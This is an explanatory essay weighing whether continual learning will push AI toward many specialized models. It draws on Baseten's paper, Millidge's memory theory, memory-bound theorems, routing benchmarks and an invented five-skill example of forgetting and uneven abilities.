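Baseten's *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era* (2026) predicts that continual learning will favor specialized models. The company thinks continual learning is "essentially solved" for narrow tasks such as summarizing documents, because a business can keep collecting data and retraining. A model that works like an employee is harder to build because nobody can list all its tasks in advance, and it may have to remember an instruction that it receives only once.

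Baseten argues that a general model has to keep all its knowledge consistent whenever it learns something, so every update could break an unrelated skill. A model that handles only insurance claims has few other skills to damage. The company therefore expects thousands and eventually millions of specialized models, with a routing layer that sends each request to the appropriate one.

The theory behind this comes from an essay by the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025). Millidge suggests that a human memory stores pointers to general representations rather than a full record. For example, a memory of an outing may point to the brain's current representation of a friend. Continual learning keeps changing that representation, which would explain why people sometimes picture an old friend at the wrong age. A brain could refresh all its memories to match its changed representations, but the work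 would grow with the number of memories. The same problem arises when any two parts of a system exchange signals while both are changing.

Millidge calls the essay "mostly speculation" and does not conclude that AI systems should specialize. The essay suggests several ways the brain may cope, such as freezing the interface between two regions or letting it change more slowly than the regions do. *Learning continually with representational drift* (2025) describes how neural representations in animals keep changing while their behavior stays stable, so drift doesn't have to destroy a skill.

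### Whether the cost grows faster than linearly

Baseten claims that the overhead of generality "grows faster than linearly with scope", but gives no measurements or derivation. The company sells model serving, and its paper ends by saying that it is building the infrastructure for thousands of specialist models. This commercial interest is a reason to look for evidence from other sources, though it doesn't make the claim wrong.

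A simple calculation shows how the claim could be true. If a system refreshes everything it knows each time it learns a new item, learning n items takes 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2 refreshes, or 5,050 for 100 items. Ten specialists learning ten items each would need only 550 in total. But this difference depends on refreshing everything every time. If old text only needs to make up a fixed share of the training data, such as the 1% in the experiments by Bethune and colleagues, the amount of replay grows only in proportion to the new material. Nobody has shown that 1% would still be enough for a model with a much wider range of skills.

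Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng (2022), in *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning*, studied a related cost, the memory a learner needs to master k tasks in a row. They proved that in the worst case it must be at least proportional to

k × d × b / ε

where d measures the complexity of the rules to be learned, b is the number of bits needed to store an example, and ε is the permitted error. The requirement grows linearly with the number of tasks. So does the memory for k separate models, which means that specialists would not escape it.

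The memory requirement falls sharply if the learner can go through the tasks more than once. With c passes, it can manage with roughly (k/ε)^(2/c) × d × b, leaving out smaller factors. After enough passes, this is close to what a single task needs. The theorems show that growth is not always faster than linear, but they don't establish how much a language model would cost to maintain, because they concern deliberately difficult cases and cover memory rather than computation.

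When tasks are related, a model may even need less training for each new skill. Davidson and Mozer (2019) trained a small image network on ten related visual tasks while requiring it to keep its earlier skills, and it learned new tasks faster after learning others.

Baseten's claim that current methods trade learning against forgetting is better supported. Thede and colleagues found that LoRA and model merging preserved more general ability only when the models also learned less about law. This is evidence that the tradeoff exists, but it doesn't show how fast the tradeoff worsens with breadth.

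### How much a general model gives up

*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that an ideal generalist, whose predictions are as good as possible on a mixture of tasks, also predicts as well as possible on each task in the mixture. A specialist does worse on another task if it has merged two situations that must be told apart for that task. For example, a claims model might treat two illnesses as the same because the insurer covers both, which would make it useless for choosing between treatments for them. The theorem doesn't cover how much training the ideal generalist would need.

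One small comparison measures how much breadth lowers performance. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) trained models with fewer than a billion weights to identify relationships in text, such as who is related to whom. The table shows their average scores.

| Model | General texts | Literary texts |
|---|---|---|
| General-text specialist | 0.772 | not tested |
| Literary specialist | not tested | 0.789 |
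| One model trained on both | 0.753 | 0.763 |

The combined model scored about two points below one specialist and three below the other. The two tasks are closely related, so the gaps might be larger for less similar tasks.

In medicine, general models have sometimes beaten specialized products. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on 1,000 test items than two clinical assistants, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* reports a similar result in the version published in Nature Medicine, which used newer general models. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes criticism of the study. The study also compared finished products rather than models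 that learn continually.

*Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a more direct comparison, between a Llama model fine-tuned on medicine and its general counterpart. The medical model understood medical jargon less well and was more overconfident about it, so specialized training doesn't guarantee an advantage even in the specialty.

### Shallow adaptation and deep skill

Vladimir Nesov, a commentator on AI progress, gives a different reason to expect continued unevenness. Nesov argues that pre-training gives a model broad but shallow intelligence, while RL gives it deep, creative intelligence in narrow skills that developers choose by hand before release. Continual learning might then help a model adapt to a job at the shallow level, which could be very valuable, without broadening its deep skills. To broaden them, the system would have to apply RL to new skills by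 itself.

Cursor's training loop already makes the two levels less distinct, because it applies RL to work that users bring to the model. But Cursor chose the field and designed the rewards, so the loop doesn't give Composer deep skills outside programming. The results on transfer also suggest that RL can have broader effects than Nesov's account implies. Nesov was mainly discussing 2026 to 2028 and thought that later methods might make RL more general.

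### Which causes of jaggedness experience could remove

Toner gives four reasons why jaggedness might last. The right-hand column of the table considers how much continual learning could help with each.

| Cause | Toner's example | Likely effect of continual learning |
|---|---|---|
| Success is hard to verify | Business strategy | Small, unless experience also brings a usable signal |
| Context is hard to put into a prompt | University finance systems | Large, but mostly within one organization |
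| Opponents try to mislead the system | Military uses | Mixed, since attackers can also supply false lessons |
| The work is partly physical | A laboratory with homemade equipment | Small without the means to gain physical experience |

Of the causes of uneven abilities, continual learning most directly addresses missing context. When work is hard to verify, users' reactions can sometimes replace a score, but the results of a business strategy may take years to appear, and by then it is difficult to tell which decision produced them.

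Physical experience can matter even when a task is done remotely. Toner describes a senior scientist with decades of laboratory work who could advise a younger colleague over a video call. Toner finds it hard to imagine an AI system giving such advice well without that hands-on experience, even though advising would count as a purely mental task.

Removing one cause of uneven abilities could make a model's abilities more uneven for a while. If a model quickly learned office systems but remained poor at strategy and laboratory work, the gap between those skills would widen. Toner accepts that AI may eventually surpass people at most or all tasks. Toner's argument concerns the order in which AI gains abilities and the time between those gains, when teams of people and AI could cover each other's weaknesses.

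### A worked example with five skills

The following scores are invented. A model has five skills, A to E, scored on a common scale, and its job uses only A and B. The standard deviation of the scores measures how uneven they are.

| Version | A | B | C | D | E | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50 | 70 | 80 | 75 | 75 | 70 | 10.5 |
| First copy, learning without forgetting | 80 | 80 | 80 | 75 | 75 | 78 | 2.4 |
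| First copy, learning with forgetting | 85 | 85 | 60 | 75 | 55 | 72 | 12.5 |
| Second copy, practiced on C and D | 40 | 60 | 90 | 90 | 70 | 70 | 19.0 |

The model's abilities become almost even without forgetting, because the job happens to exercise its two weakest skills. When the model does forget, the job skills end up at 85 each, but its abilities overall become more uneven. The average still rises by two points, so neither the average nor a test of the job would show the losses in C and E.

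The result also depends on how much each skill counts, and the table gives all five equal weight. If A and B account for 90% of the requests and the other skills share the rest equally, the standard deviation weighted by use falls from 10.7 in the original to 7.0 in the first copy with forgetting. With these numbers, the copy is more even than the original whenever A and B make up more than about two-thirds of the requests. The copy's employer could therefore reasonably conclude that experience had made its abilities more even, while a researcher using a broad set of tests could reasonably conclude that they had become more uneven.

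The second copy began with the same abilities but had a different job. Practice strengthened skills it was already good at, while its A and B skills got worse. If the first copy also forgets, the two differ by 45 points on A and by an average of 26 points across the five skills. A user who knows one copy well could badly misjudge the other.

### When a lost skill matters

People specialize too, and Baseten gives the example of a surgeon who doesn't also know tax law and Mandarin. It suggests that the brain copes with continual learning by not trying to be good at everything. On that view, uneven abilities are no more worrying in a model than in an employee.

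This comparison is fair for skills that nobody will need, but a lost skill matters more when the job occasionally requires it. Suppose an insurer's model handles 900 routine claims and ten frauds a day. Suppose also that practice cuts its errors on routine claims from 4% to 2% but raises the share of frauds it misses from 10% to 30%. The model now makes 18 fewer routine errors a day and misses two more frauds, so the insurer is worse off if a missed fraud costs more than nine routine errors.

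Rare cases can also prevent a company from fully automating a job. Mollick describes a study in which GPT-4.1 took two days to reproduce and update 12 Cochrane reviews (detailed summaries of medical research), which would normally have taken about 12 work-years. But the model couldn't open supplementary files or email researchers for unpublished data. These problems caused fewer than 1% of the errors, yet a person still had to deal with them. The model in this study lacked access rather than skill, but losing a rarely used skill could create a similar bottleneck.

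*On Jaggedness* (Coey, 2026) distinguishes jobs where one success is enough from jobs where one failure can be disastrous. A model searching for a mathematical proof can fail in many ways and still be useful if it finds one correct proof. A chatbot that talks to vulnerable people must meet a high minimum standard. Forgetting is therefore much more dangerous in the second kind of job, even if it lowers the model's average performance by the same amount.

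If the first copy changes jobs and now needs C, it starts at 60 instead of the original 80. People also get rusty, but Millidge notes that they often recover an old skill after a little practice. A model might too, if the skill is inaccessible rather than erased. Unlike with a person, the company can also go back to a saved copy of the original. That copy would have the old skills but none of the lessons from the previous job, unless the company had stored those separately.

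Gaps in a person's abilities are also easier to predict than gaps in an AI's. People have job titles, qualifications and reputations that show what they can do, so most patients know not to ask a surgeon about tax. Coey warns that AI may be "jagged in an alien way" that existing institutions can't handle. If each copy kept changing at work, even a reliable description of its abilities could soon be out of date.

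Sutskever expects competition to produce specialists, because once one company has used a great deal of computing power and experience to become excellent at litigation, others may prefer a different field to repeating that work. Patel objected that a single company could have a copy of its model learn every job. Sutskever called this a valid argument but had a "strong intuition" that things would turn out otherwise.

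### Routing between specialists

Specialists could cover each other's gaps if a router sent each task to the best one. In the five-skill example, a perfect router choosing between the second copy and the first copy with forgetting would score 85, 85, 90, 90 and 70. The average would be 84, well above either copy alone. But E would still score below the original model's 75, because both specialists had lost some of that skill. Keeping the original as a third option would bring E back to 75.

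Coey describes a similar model for dividing work between people and AI, and notes that it works less well for messy jobs. Suppose a job requires A and then C, and treat the scores as independent chances of success. If a different specialist does each step, the job succeeds 0.85 × 0.90 = 76.5% of the time. If one copy does both steps, the specialist in A succeeds 51% of the time, the specialist in C 36%, and a copy that learned without forgetting 64%. The specialists therefore do best only if someone can split the work cleanly and pass along everything the next specialist needs.

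Real routers are far from perfect. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) tested ten routing methods with 33 models and 21 sets of questions. The models complemented one another strongly, but several recent methods, including commercial routers, failed to beat a simple baseline reliably. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) lists the benchmark's average scores:

| Way of choosing a model | Average score |
|---|---|
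| Random choice | 48.79 |
| Best single model for everything | 68.01 |
| Best router | 71.94 |
| Best model for each set of questions, chosen afterwards | 73.10 |
| A model that got each question right, if there was one | 91.64 |

The best router closed only about 17% of the gap between the best single model and a perfect router. Probably no router could close the whole gap, because with 33 models there is a fair chance that at least one will get the right answer by guessing. Even so, knowing the subject of a question is not enough to tell which model will answer it correctly.

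*The Routing Plateau* (2026) reached a similar conclusion after testing 21 methods. More training data, larger encoders (the models that represent each question for the router) and additional fine-tuning raised accuracy by an average of only 1.24 percentage points. The routers had to predict which model would succeed before any of them had attempted the question. Letting a model begin its answer and report its confidence might help, but it would take more computation.

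These benchmarks use models with fixed abilities. If the specialists kept learning, the router would also have to track which abilities each had gained and lost. Baseten's specialists would communicate through ordinary software interfaces rather than shared internal signals, which avoids the drift Millidge describes. But a specialist can still lose the skill the router selects it for, even if its interface stays the same.

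Developers can also put the specialists inside one model. *Upcycling Language Models for Multiple Specialized Domains* (2026) trained an internal router to favor a general expert for general requests. Of ten general tests on a Llama model, only two scores fell, both by less than 0.6 points. General performance was worse without this router training. A design like this could preserve broad skills while adding specialized ones, as long as the router recognized when an unusual request during a specialist job needed the general expert.
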